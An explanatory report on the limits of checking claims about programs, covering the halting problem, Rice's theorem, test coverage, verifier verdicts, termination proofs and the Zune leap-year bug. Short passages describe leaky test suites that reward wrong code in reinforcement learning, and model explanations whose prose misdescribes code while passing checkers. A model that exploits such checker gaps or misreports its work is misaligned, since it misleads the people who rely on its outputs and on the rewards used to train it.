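# Limits on checking claims about what programs do: undecidability, test coverage and error in reward signals

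## What it means to check a claim about a program

Program verification is the branch of computer science that studies whether a program does what someone claims it does. These claims come from programmers' comments, manuals, notes attached to bug fixes and, increasingly, the explanations that language models write alongside their code. A machine can check some of them quickly, but no general method can exist for checking others, as follows from theorems by Alan Turing and Henry Gordon Rice. This matters for artificial intelligence because developers now train language models on the results of automatic checkers, so a checker's mistakes can affect what a model learns.

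### One function and four sentences about it

Here is a small function in the programming language Python. It receives a list of whole numbers under the name `xs`.

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

A person or a language model might explain it like this:

> The function contains one loop. On the list [3, 9, 4] it returns 9. For every non-empty list of whole numbers it returns the largest element. It finds the winning bid in an auction.

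Each of the four claims has to be checked differently. The claim about the loop concerns the text of the code, so reading the code settles it. Running the function once settles the claim about [3, 9, 4]. The claim about every non-empty list covers infinitely many runs, so nobody can check it by trying them all. The claim about the auction concerns something that isn't in the code, so checking it requires information from outside the code.

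This division largely follows the Block Model, a framework from programming education. *Fostering Program Comprehension in Novice Programmers* (Izu, Schulte and colleagues, 2019) describes the model as having three dimensions: a program's text, its execution and its purpose. The paper says purpose is "not an intrinsic property of a program" and gives the example of `1.8 * t + 32`, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit only if `t` holds a temperature. The auction sentence also depends on how the program is used. If a city hires a builder by auction, the lowest offer wins, so the sentence is false even though the code hasn't changed. For checking, execution must be further divided into a single run and all runs, because claims about the two differ so much in what it takes to settle them.

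Explanations of programs rarely come already divided into separate claims, so the usual first step is to split them into atomic claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) scores such splits on whether the claims are clear, distinct and self-contained, and whether together they cover the whole meaning without repetition. By that standard, "it returns the largest element" is still too big, because it contains at least three claims: the function stops, the value it returns is in the list, and no element of the list is greater than that value. A wrong program can satisfy some of these and fail the others. A function that always returns the first element stops and returns a value from the list, but other elements may be greater. A function that returns the true maximum plus one satisfies the third claim, but its value need not be in the list.

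Real explanations contain errors at each of these levels. *ReFEree* (2026), a method for evaluating code summaries, distinguishes wrong names, wrong types, wrong descriptions of what the code does or what it is for, and content unrelated to the code.

Even a claim about purpose can be partly checked if it is split into smaller claims. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (2026) proposes doing this for programs that a language model has written from a plain-language request. The claim that the program is adequate is the root of a tree, and each claim branches into smaller ones until observable evidence ought to support each leaf. A checker then verifies that the smaller claims imply the larger one, and verifies whichever leaves it can. For the auction, the leaves might be that the bids arrive as a non-empty list of whole numbers, that the function returns the largest element, and that the highest bid wins.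 Only the second is about `largest` itself. The third is a rule of the auction, so it can't be found by analyzing the code.

### What a program computes and how it looks

A behavioral claim is a statement about what a program does when it runs. The behavioral properties that matter most for the theory are *semantic properties*, which depend only on what a program computes. If two programs compute the same thing, either both have a given semantic property or neither does. A *syntactic property* depends on the program's text.

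Suppose a programmer replaces the body of `largest` with the line `return sorted(xs)[-1]`, which sorts the list and takes the last element. The claim about the loop is now false, because the loop is gone. The claim about the largest element is still true, because the results are the same for every list of whole numbers. Brown University teaches the same distinction with Turing machines, the simple mathematical computers on which the theory rests. A property is "extensional" (another word for semantic) if machines with identical input/output behavior either all have it or all lack it. Having three states is not an extensional property.

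Some claims about a program's behavior are not semantic in this strict sense. "The function compares each element with `best` exactly once" describes what happens during a run, but it is false of the sorting version, which returns the same results. Claims about speed and memory are not semantic either. The distinction matters because Rice's theorem, the main impossibility result, applies only to semantic properties.

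### Specifications, tests and proofs

Before a machine can check the claim about every list, someone has to say exactly what "largest" means. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program should do, against which a checker can compare it. For `largest` it could have two parts. The precondition, which must hold before the function starts, is that `xs` is a non-empty list of whole numbers. The postcondition, which must hold when the function finishes, is that the result is in `xs` and that no element of `xs` is greater. In Python the postcondition fits on one line:

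```python
assert result in xs and all(x <= result for x in xs)
```

An assertion in Python is a condition that the interpreter evaluates while the program runs. If the condition is false, the program stops with an error.

An assertion can expose an error that a prose explanation hides. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) describe a function that merges overlapping intervals, accompanied by the explanation that the intervals should be sorted before merging. The code sorts them by end point, but the merging step needs them sorted by start point. A reader who compares the explanation with the code sees a call to a sorting routine and may well be satisfied. An assertion that compares neighboring start points fails on the input [[10, 20], [1, 100]].

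A precise assertion can still be too weak to catch an error. For example, `len(intervals) >= 0` is true of every list, so it can never reject anything. Le-Anh and colleagues found that language models often write assertions that are too weak or wrong. They asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, to add assertions to correct programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the assertions scored 0.90 for being executable, 0.63 for holding on correct runs, and only 0.26 for rejecting deliberately broken versions of the program.

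Translating a claim from prose into formal terms can itself introduce errors. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), a language model extracts the claims from an explanation and translates them into formal statements, which a checker compares with a formal description of the code. If the model mistranslates a sentence, the checker may give a correct verdict on a claim different from the one in the explanation.

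One way to check a program against its specification is to test it. A *test* is one run on a chosen input, followed by a judgment on the output. The *test oracle* is the basis for that judgment. It can be an expected value that a person wrote down (9 for the list [3, 9, 4]), a trusted second program, or an assertion like the one above, which works for any permitted input. *Coverage* is the share of a program's lines, branches or conditions that a set of tests has executed.

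A single test on [3, 9, 4] gives `largest` full line and branch coverage, because it executes every line and the `if` goes both ways (9 is greater than 3, and 4 is not greater than 9). If the programmer had written `best = 0` instead of `best = xs[0]`, the test would still pass with 100 percent coverage, but the function would be wrong, returning 0 for [-5, -2] instead of -2. That input is a *witness*, a piece of evidence that a machine can check to confirm or refute a claim. It refutes the claim about every list, which passing tests alone cannot confirm because there are always more lists.

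Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, describe *static analysis* as reasoning about the behavior of programs without running them, which generally requires approximation. For instance, an analyzer might track only a range for each variable. If all elements of `xs` lie between 0 and 100, it can determine that `best` does too, and confirm that the result never exceeds 100. It cannot confirm that the result is the largest element, because the ranges don't contain that information. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see a similar limit in practice. They describe static analyzers as good at finding faulty patterns at the level of the programming language, but much less suited to checking requirements about what the program is supposed to achieve.

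*Bounded model checking* automatically searches all executions in which each loop runs at most k times. With k = 5, it covers `largest` for lists of up to five elements, but not longer ones. For this reason, *Viverra* (2026), a system that annotates generated code with verified facts, ties each fact to the bound under which it holds.

A *formal proof* can cover all lists. It is a chain of reasoning from the code to the specification, in steps small enough for a program to check. The proof for `largest` shows that a statement stays true throughout the loop: `best` is an element of `xs`, and no element visited so far is greater than `best`. This is true at the start, because `best` is `xs[0]` and the loop has visited nothing. It also stays true at each step. If the next element is greater than `best`, `best` takes its value and is then at least as great as everything visited. Otherwise, `best`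 stays the same and is still at least as great as everything visited. The list is finite, so the loop ends after visiting every element, and the statement is then the postcondition. The proof fails at the start for the version with `best = 0`, because 0 might not be in the list. A proof shows only that the code meets the specification, so it would still succeed if returning the largest element were the wrong requirement.

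### Three verdicts and two kinds of error

A checker can judge a claim true, false or unknown. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) has compared automatic verification tools since 2012, and its *Call for Participation* defines these verdicts. "True" means that no path through the program violates the specification, and "false" means that at least one path does. "Unknown" covers everything else, including crashes and running out of time or memory. In many categories, the tool must support a true or false verdict with a witness, which a separate program then tries to confirm.

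"Unknown" is a common outcome. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports the results of the latest competition, which gave tools up to 15 minutes of processor time for each task. UAutomizer, the overall winner on C programs, solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks. It gave the right verdict on another 736, but no validator confirmed the required witness. It also raised seven false alarms and produced three wrong proofs. It gave no verdict on the remaining tasks, which were more than half of the total.

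A *sound checker* never accepts a false claim, though it may answer "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A King's College London course handout points out that an analysis could handle even the halting problem, the classic unsolvable question of whether a program ever stops, by always answering "don't know". Such a checker would be sound but useless, so people also want a decent share of definite answers. UAutomizer's three wrong proofs show that even a leading tool can be unsound.

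A checker can get a verdict wrong in two ways. In a *false acceptance*, it accepts a false claim or a wrong program, as the test on [3, 9, 4] does with the `best = 0` version. In a *false rejection*, it rejects a true claim or a right program. A test that requires a particular type of error for an empty list would falsely reject `largest`, because the specification doesn't cover empty lists. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward training, mentions a mathematics checker that compares answers as strings of characters and may therefore treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different.

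Many papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but they disagree on which is which. In work on reward training, a positive is an answer that passes, while in work on bug-finding it is a reported bug. A wrong program that passes the check is therefore a false positive for Gupta and Joshi but a false negative in *Static Analysis*, a set of course slides.

| | False acceptance | False rejection |
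|---|---|---|
| What happens | A wrong program or false claim gets through | A right program or true claim fails the check |
| Gupta and Joshi | False positive | False negative |
| *Static Analysis* | False negative | False positive |
| SV-COMP | Missed bug | False alarm |

To avoid confusion, this report uses only the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" from here on. The two errors need not be equally bad. SV-COMP awards 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly found bug. It deducts 16 points for a false rejection and 32 for a false acceptance, so one missed bug cancels the points from sixteen correct proofs.

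### From a verdict to a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on verdicts like these. The model writes several answers to each task, and a *verifier*, the program or model that decides whether an output earns reward, scores each one, typically with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For code, the verifier is usually a set of tests. Training then compares each score with the average of its group and makes the better-scored answers more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely. In the experiments in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), for example, the model writes eight Python programs per task. If two pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing programs score 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. The standard method, as Gupta and Joshi explain, also divides these differences by the spread of scores within the group. If all eight pass or all eight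 fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

This arithmetic depends only on whether a program passed, not on whether it is right. If the tests for `largest` contain only lists of positive numbers, the `best = 0` version earns the same reward as the correct one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that this differs from random noise, because a weak set of tests that accepts a wrong program once will accept the same program on every later attempt. The damage this does in training depends on the kind of error as well as its rate.

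### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers also use the word "faithful" for explanations, in two senses. Here, a faithful explanation is one whose claims are true of the program it describes. In much of the literature on language models, it is one that reports how the model arrived at its answer. A model could reproduce `largest` from memory and then explain correctly, line by line, why it works. That explanation would be true of the code even if it had nothing to do with how the model produced it. Xu and colleagues use "semantic faithfulness" to require both, but each needs its own check, because running or analyzing the program can test claims about the program but cannot show what went on inside the model.

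Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, study the sense that concerns the model's reasoning, but one of their results is also a warning for the other sense. They trained models to write explanations containing short, structured claims that a program can check. In their experiment on code, a simple classifier could recover the verifier's output from the model's internal state with 98.6 percent accuracy. The structured claims were correct, but the fluent prose around them described unrelated algorithms. A checker that looked only at the structured claims would have passed those explanations.

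## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

No checker can settle every claim about how every program behaves. This limit also applies to language models, since a model running on a computer is a program. The best-known proof of this limit concerns one of the simplest claims, that a program stops.

### No program decides halting

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and an input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. A problem is *decidable* if a single procedure always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer, and *undecidable* otherwise.

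To prove that halting is undecidable, suppose that somebody has written a function `halts(p, x)`. It returns `True` if the program with text `p` stops on input `x` and `False` if that program runs forever, and it always returns one or the other. Then anyone can write this:

```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
    return "done"
```

A program's text is data, so a program can receive its own text as input. Let `c` be the full text of `contrary`, including the code of `halts`. When `contrary(c)` runs, it first calls `halts(c, c)`, which must return `True` if this run will stop and `False` if it won't. If `halts` returns `True`, `contrary` enters the endless loop and never stops. If `halts` returns `False`, `contrary` skips the loop and stops. The result is wrong in both cases, so `halts` cannot exist.

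For any attempt at `halts`, the argument also produces a specific program on which the attempt gives a wrong answer or no answer. A programmer could add that case by hand, but the repaired checker has a different `contrary` and fails on that one.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with this result, contains neither the halting problem nor this proof. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and one of the questions he proved undecidable was whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis gave the problem its name. Hamkins and Nenu still consider it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the printing problem and the halting problem translate easily into each other.

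### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to almost everything people want to know about what programs compute. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program computes, including which inputs make it run forever. It is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. By the theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

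The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Take any program M and any input w, and a program g that has the property. Combine them into a new program:

```python
def Q(x):
    M(w)         # run M on w and ignore the result
    return g(x)
```

If M stops on w, Q returns g(x), so it computes the same thing as g and has the property. If M runs forever on w, Q runs forever on every input x. Assume for now that a program that loops on every input lacks the property. Then Q has the property exactly when M stops on w, so a checker that decided the property for Q would also decide halting for M. No such checker can exist. The argument requires only writing Q, not running it, and writing it takes a moment even if M would run forever.

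The assumption fails for some properties. For example, a program that loops on every input has the property "never returns 0". In that case the proof uses the opposite property, because swapping a checker's yes and no answers turns it into a checker for the opposite property. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that works without establishing whether the looping program has the property.

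Consider the claim "this function returns 0 for some input". It is semantic, because it concerns only outputs. It is also non-trivial, because a function that always returns 0 satisfies it and one that always returns 1 does not. With the first of these as g, the construction gives:

```python
def Q(x):
    M(w)
    return 0
```

Suppose a checker could decide, for every function, whether it returns 0 for some input. To learn whether a program M stops on input w, we could give the checker a two-line function Q that runs M on w and then returns 0. If the checker answers "yes", Q returns 0 for some input, so M stops on w. If it answers "no", Q never returns 0, so M never stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker exists.

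If g is a correct sorting function, the same steps show that it is undecidable whether a function sorts its input. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) contain a version of this proof for the function that adds one to a number.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover claims about how a program runs. Some of these are easy to decide, such as whether a program stops within five steps on a given input, which can be checked by running it for five steps. Many others are undecidable. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) extends the theorem to properties such as running time and relations between variables. No procedure can decide, for example, whether a program's running time grows no faster than n log n, a typical rate for good sorting methods. The extended theorem has technical conditions that some descriptions of a run, such as the number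 of different variables it accesses, don't meet.

### Three ways out

These theorems rule out any checking procedure that covers all programs, always stops and is always right. Some checking is possible if any one of these requirements is dropped.

One option is to restrict the programs. In a language without `while` loops or recursion, where the computer fixes the number of repetitions before each loop begins, every program stops. Halting is then no longer a question, but other claims remain hard. Consider this function, in which `stops_within` runs M on w for at most n steps and reports whether it stopped:

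```python
def f(n):
    return 0 if stops_within(M, w, n) else 1
```

For any program M and input w, we can write a program that always stops and returns 0 for some input exactly when M stops on w. "Returns 0 for some input" is therefore undecidable even for programs that always stop. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) shows which properties are decidable in languages where every program stops. These properties are built from conditions on finitely many outputs, such as "returns 7 for input 3", and conditions on how short a program can be and still reproduce the first outputs.

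Another option is to let the checker answer "unknown". Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* to solve the Busy Beaver problem for five states, which is to find the longest run that a five-state Turing machine can make before halting when it starts on a blank tape. They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. They wrote a series of partial checkers that return "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown", and passed each machine along the series. Most of these checkers look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one and has no step leading out of it. The proof for `largest` used the same kind of reasoning, a statement that stays true at every step.

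None of the checkers could decide thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into an infinite loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the answer by running it. The full proof, checked in the proof assistant Coq, shows that the longest finite run is 47,176,870 steps. The same checkers have not been enough for machines with six states.

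The last option is to accept errors, and how many a checker must make depends on the programming language. For Turing machines whose tape has a left end, *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* gives a fast method that decides halting for a share of machines approaching 100 percent as the number of states grows. The result is less impressive than it sounds because most of these machines soon run off the end of the tape.

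Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, studied *optimal* programming languages. An optimal language can produce anything another language can, using a program at most a fixed number of bits longer. For every checker that tries to decide whether programs in such a language halt, the share of programs on which it gives a wrong answer or no answer stays above some positive level as programs get longer. This is true even if the checker can make random choices.

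The proof uses H, the number of programs of up to n bits that stop. Anyone who knew H could run all those programs side by side, wait until H of them had stopped, and conclude that the rest never would. Knowing H would solve the halting problem up to that length, so no program much shorter than n bits can output H. A checker whose share of errors shrank to zero as n grew would give a close estimate of H, which would make such a program possible. The result doesn't give an error rate for the programs people write, which are a very unusual sample of all possible programs.

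A checker's designer can also choose which kind of error it makes. Baldan and colleagues proved that if a checker always stops with yes or no and accepts every program that has a non-trivial property, it must also accept infinitely many programs that lack it. The same result, applied to the opposite property, means that a checker that always stops and never confirms a false claim must fail to confirm infinitely many true ones.

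### Claims that one run can confirm or refute

Some undecidable claims are harder to check than others, depending on how their logical form combines "there is" and "for every".

If a program stops on a given input, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. If it doesn't stop, the run never ends, and the observer never learns this from watching it. The claim that a program stops on a given input is therefore *semi-decidable*, meaning that some procedure confirms every true case but may run forever on false ones.

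"This function returns 0 for some input" is semi-decidable too. Trying the inputs one after another could get stuck on the first, so the search runs the function on input 0 for one step, then on inputs 0 and 1 for two steps each, then on inputs 0, 1 and 2 for three steps each, and so on. If the function returns 0 for any input, this search eventually finds such an input.

"The program never crashes" means that no input makes it crash at any step. One run can refute this claim, as when `largest` from the previous section crashes on the empty list because there is no `xs[0]`. Runs without a crash don't confirm it, however many there are.

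If a claim and its negation are both semi-decidable, the claim is decidable, because a checker can run the two confirming procedures side by side until one succeeds. Halting is semi-decidable but not decidable, so no procedure can confirm every true case of "M never stops on w".

"The program stops on every input" means that for every input there is a step by which it has stopped. A finished run confirms this for one input only, and an unfinished run refutes nothing, because it may still stop later. Two constructions show that no cleverer method would work in general. The two-line Q above stops on every input exactly when M stops on w, so a procedure that refuted every false case would confirm that M never stops. For the other direction, take this function:

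```python
def R(x):
    if stops_within(M, w, x):
        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

R stops on every input exactly when M never stops on w. A procedure that could confirm every true claim that a program stops on every input could also confirm every true claim that a program never stops on a given input, which no procedure can do.

| Claim | Logical form | Can one procedure confirm every true case? | Can one procedure refute every false case? |
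|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on this input within 1,000 steps | No unbounded search | Yes | Yes |
| Stops on this input | There is a step | Yes | No |
| Returns 0 for some input | There is an input and a step | Yes | No |
| Never crashes | For every input and every step | No | Yes |
| Stops on every input | For every input there is a step | No | No |

The claim that a function returns the right answer for every input combines two of these forms. It says that the function stops on every input and that it never returns a wrong answer. No procedure can confirm or refute the first part in general, but a single run can refute the second if there is a way to recognize a wrong answer. Splitting the claim therefore helps even when nobody can settle all of it.

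### The Rice–Shapiro theorem

Rice's theorem concerns procedures that always answer, while the Rice–Shapiro theorem covers semantic properties that are semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure can confirm every true case but need not answer otherwise. If a program has such a property, some finite set of its input-output pairs guarantees it, so every other program that gives the same outputs on those inputs also has the property.

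"Returns 0 for some input" passes this test because a single pair, such as input 17 and output 0, is enough to establish it, whatever the function does elsewhere. "Returns the largest element of every non-empty list" doesn't pass, because a program could be right on any finite number of lists and wrong on another. No procedure can therefore confirm this claim for every program that satisfies it.

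For the main step of the proof, suppose a procedure confirms a property for exactly the programs that have it. Suppose also that g has the property, but that any program that answers like g on only finitely many inputs and runs forever on the rest lacks it. The proof replaces the last line of R with `return g(x)`. If M never stops on w, R computes the same thing as g, so the procedure confirms that R has the property. If M stops after s steps, R answers like g for inputs below s and loops on all others, so it lacks the property and the procedure never confirms it. The procedure would therefore confirm exactly those cases in which M never stops, which is impossible. A similar construction shows that a program with a semi-decidable property keeps it when changed to give outputs on inputs where it used to run forever.

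As Hoyrup explains, the semantic properties that a procedure can confirm from a program's text are exactly those it could confirm from the program's outputs alone. This theorem concerns procedures that confirm every true case. A program that searches for proofs can confirm many claims about all inputs, as long as it misses others. The formal proof for `largest`, which covers infinitely many lists without running `largest` on any of them, is therefore consistent with the theorem.

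A program's text does help if the checker already knows that every program it receives always stops. In 1958, Richard Friedberg constructed a property that, in this case, a procedure can confirm from the text but not from outputs alone. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, identified the extra information in the text as an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. Only finitely many programs are within that limit, so a checker can compare outputs and eliminate the wrong candidates.

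### The objection that real computers are finite

The proofs above assume that a program can use unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with finite memory has finitely many states. If a program receives no outside input and makes no random choices, its complete state determines everything it does next, so once a state repeats, the program will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such a program, because one can run it until it stops or a state repeats. Detecting a repeat doesn't require storing all the earlier states. One can run two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other, and if the program loops, both copies will eventually be in the same state at the same time.

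The objection is mathematically correct, but the method has little practical use. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which allows 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps. Many programs stop or repeat a state much sooner, but a program that uses its memory as a counter can pass through nearly all the states before doing either.

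A cleverer method might avoid running through the states, but there is a proven limit on how much this can help when the question is whether a program stops within k steps, with k written in ordinary digits. Adding one digit to k multiplies the number of steps by about ten, and no method can answer all such questions in a time that grows only as a polynomial (roughly, a fixed power) of the question's length.

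Rice's theorem also has counterparts for finite systems. Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot (2025), in *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds*, study automata networks, which are finite collections of cells that update their states together. Biologists use them to model interacting genes. A network of n two-state cells has 2^n configurations, although a small circuit may be enough to describe its update rule. If a question about the network's behavior can be expressed in a certain standard logic, and the answer is "yes" for infinitely many possible behaviors and "no" for infinitely many others, then answering it is NP-hard or coNP-hard. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly when given a witness, and coNP-hard means the same for "no" answers.

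Deciding whether some configuration stays unchanged is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and also in NP, and one such configuration confirms a yes. Deciding whether all configurations stay unchanged is coNP-complete, and one that changes establishes a no. This resembles the division between claims that one run can confirm and claims that one run can refute. The proof also resembles Rice's, because it builds a network that has the property exactly when a given logical formula can be made true.

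This kind of hardness rests partly on conjecture. Most theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, but nobody has proved it. A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, holds that for some problems no method is much faster than trying nearly every possible answer. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved this hypothesis. No such result can overturn the halting theorem, because its proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

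### What undecidability means for a single program

Undecidability is about procedures that must handle infinitely many programs. For one program and one input, the halting question has a definite answer, and one of two trivial procedures gives it: "always answer yes" or "always answer no". The difficulty is to know which one. Here is a short program for which that is very hard:

```python
x, even, odd = 8, 0, 0
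while odd <= 2 * even:
    if x % 2 == 0:
        even += 1
    else:
        odd += 1
    x = 3 * x // 2
```

The loop repeatedly multiplies a number by 1.5, rounding down each time, and ends if odd numbers ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one. It is a translation of Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine that Blanchard and colleagues listed as unsolved in 2025. They cite an estimate of about 5 × 10^-224394395 for the probability that it ever halts, which is overwhelming evidence that it runs forever but not a proof.

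Understanding a program better doesn't always show whether it halts, either. In 2026 a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, built on the Gemini model, found rules that describe the behavior of 11 other six-state machines and proved them in the proof assistant Lean. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reported that it was still unknown whether any of the 11 halts (*ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности*, 2026).

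Deciding whether a single program halts can be as hard as solving a famous problem in mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, because it searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. A third machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, this cannot be proved within ZF, only from stronger axioms.

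Programmers rarely write code like this. They usually have a reason to expect that a loop will end, and automatic termination provers can often find such a reason. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out checking a particular function. Tools can also fail for reasons other than the theorem. When a verifier such as UAutomizer returns no verdict on a task, the task still has a definite answer, which might be found with a better tool or more processor time.

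## Does it always stop? The Zune clock failure and termination provers

On 31 December 2008, the 30-gigabyte model of the Zune, Microsoft's portable music player, froze and would not restart. Microsoft's *30GB Zune issues noted today, related to time and the leap year* (2008) traced the failure to the driver for the internal clock, which mishandled the last day of a leap year. Microsoft offered no patch and told owners to wait until 1 January, let the battery run flat, recharge it and switch the player on again. The cause was a loop of about ten lines that ends on almost every day but did not end on that day.

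### A loop that sticks on day 366

The player stored the date as a number of days, with 1 January 1980 as day 1. The loop converted this number into a year and a day within that year. Make:'s *Cause of ZUNE leapyear problem* (2008) printed the code the same day and identified it as a date routine from the chip maker Freescale. Translated into Python, it reads:

```python
year = 1980
while days > 365:
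    if is_leap(year):
        if days > 366:
            days = days - 366
            year = year + 1
    else:
        days = days - 365
        year = year + 1
```

Each round is meant to remove one year's days and move `year` forward by one. On 31 December 2008, `days` starts at 10,593. After 28 rounds the loop has removed the 10,227 days of the years 1980 to 2007, so `year` is 2008 and `days` is 366. Both values are correct, but the loop continues because 366 is greater than 365. Since 2008 is a leap year, the code then tests whether `days` is greater than 366. It isn't, so nothing changes, and the next round begins with the same two values.

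*Debugging the Zune Blackout*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the same trace but starts it at 10,592, which is one day too few. From there the loop would end normally with day 365.

A Microsoft employee explains in Microsoft's *hello w0rld0* that the bug disabled the whole player because the software reads the date while starting up. Every restart that day entered the same loop. On 1 January, `days` was one higher, so its value was 367 when the loop reached 2008. The loop then subtracted 366 and ended correctly on day 1 of 2009.

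Only one day in 1,461 triggers the bug, so a programmer who tried a handful of dates would probably have missed it. Testing each day of one leap year would have caught it. Since 1980 was a leap year, the inputs 1 to 366 are enough. The loop ends at once for the first 365 and never ends for 366. A run that exceeds the tester's time limit might just be slow, but this loop should need only one round per year. Testing every date the player could ever meet would also have been practical, since a century has only 36,525 days.

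The most obvious repair is to change `days > 366` to `days >= 366`. The loop then always ends, but the result on 31 December 2008 is day 0 of 2009. A correct repair keeps the test and adds an `else: break`, which ends the loop on day 366. A commenter on the Princeton CITP post pointed out that the same source file contained a second, almost identical routine without the bug.

### A loop that testing cannot settle

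The following loop is shorter, and nobody knows whether it always ends:

```python
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

Starting from 5, `n` takes the values 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, it climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 rounds to reach 1. The Collatz conjecture is the claim that the loop ends for every positive whole number.

By November 2026, Barina had confirmed this for all numbers below about 2^71, or 2.4 × 10^21 (*Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*). A modern graphics processor checks about a trillion numbers in five seconds, so one processor would take about 345 years to check the whole range. *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (Barina, 2025) describes dividing the work among thousands of parallel workers on several European supercomputers.

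All this testing leaves infinitely many numbers unchecked, and it might not reveal a counterexample even if it reached one. A finite run would show if `n` returned to an earlier value without reaching 1, but if `n` kept growing without limit, every run would look like an unusually long one that might still reach 1.

Mathematicians have therefore looked for proofs, with partial success so far. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents and mathematicians share formal mathematics, lists a September 2026 proof by Lech Mazur, checked in Lean, that some fixed positive fraction of numbers reach 1 in at most 10.46 times their natural logarithm steps. The full conjecture was still open in late November, when Evans (2026), in *Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, recalled Paul Erdős's verdict that mathematics may not be ready for such problems.

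### Proving that a loop ends

The usual way to prove that a loop ends is to find a *ranking function*, a quantity calculated from the program's variables that falls in every round and cannot fall forever. A whole number that never goes below zero cannot fall forever, but a fraction can, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a good example:

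```python
while b != 0:
    a, b = b, a % b
```

Suppose `a` and `b` start as non-negative whole numbers. In each round, `b` becomes the remainder of dividing `a` by `b`, which is always smaller than the old `b`. So `b` falls in every round and never goes below zero, which makes it a ranking function. Starting from 48 and 18, `b` takes the values 18, 12, 6 and 0. The argument covers every permitted pair of numbers, including those nobody has tried. It also limits the running time, because the loop can't take more rounds than the starting value of `b`.

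Sometimes no single variable falls in every round. In this loop, `read_number()` returns any whole number from zero up, perhaps typed by a user:

```python
while x > 0:
    if y > 0:
        y = y - 1
    else:
        x = x - 1
        y = read_number()
```

When `x` falls, `y` may jump from 0 to a billion. The ranking function here is the pair (`x`, `y`), ordered like words in a dictionary, with `x` as the first letter. The pair (1, 1000000000) comes before (2, 0), so every round moves to an earlier pair. The loop always ends, because `x` can fall only finitely often and between falls `y` counts down from a finite number. However, nobody can say in advance how many rounds it will take.

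For the repaired Zune loop, `days` is a ranking function, because each round either subtracts at least 365 or leaves the loop. Trying `days` on the original loop exposes the bug. Of the three paths through the body, one subtracts 366, one subtracts 365, and the one for a leap year with exactly 366 days left subtracts nothing. The proof fails on that path, so the programmer knows which input to try. Another commenter on the Princeton CITP post similarly argued that an automatic analysis would have found a path through the loop that changes no variable.

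If a loop like Collatz's always ends, the number of rounds left is a ranking function, since it falls by one each round. But it can't be used to prove that the loop always ends, because we would have to know that already to know that the number is finite for every `n`. A prover needs a quantity whose fall it can verify by looking at one round at a time, and nobody has found one for Collatz. The value of `n` itself doesn't work, because it rises whenever `n` is odd and greater than 1.

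### Proving that a loop never ends

A program that nothing outside affects will run forever once its state repeats. For the Zune loop, the state consists of `days` and `year`. One round leaves (366, 2008) unchanged, so every later round will too. This repeated state is a good witness because anyone can check it by running 29 rounds.

A loop can also run forever without repeating a state:

```python
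while x > 0:
    x = x + y
```

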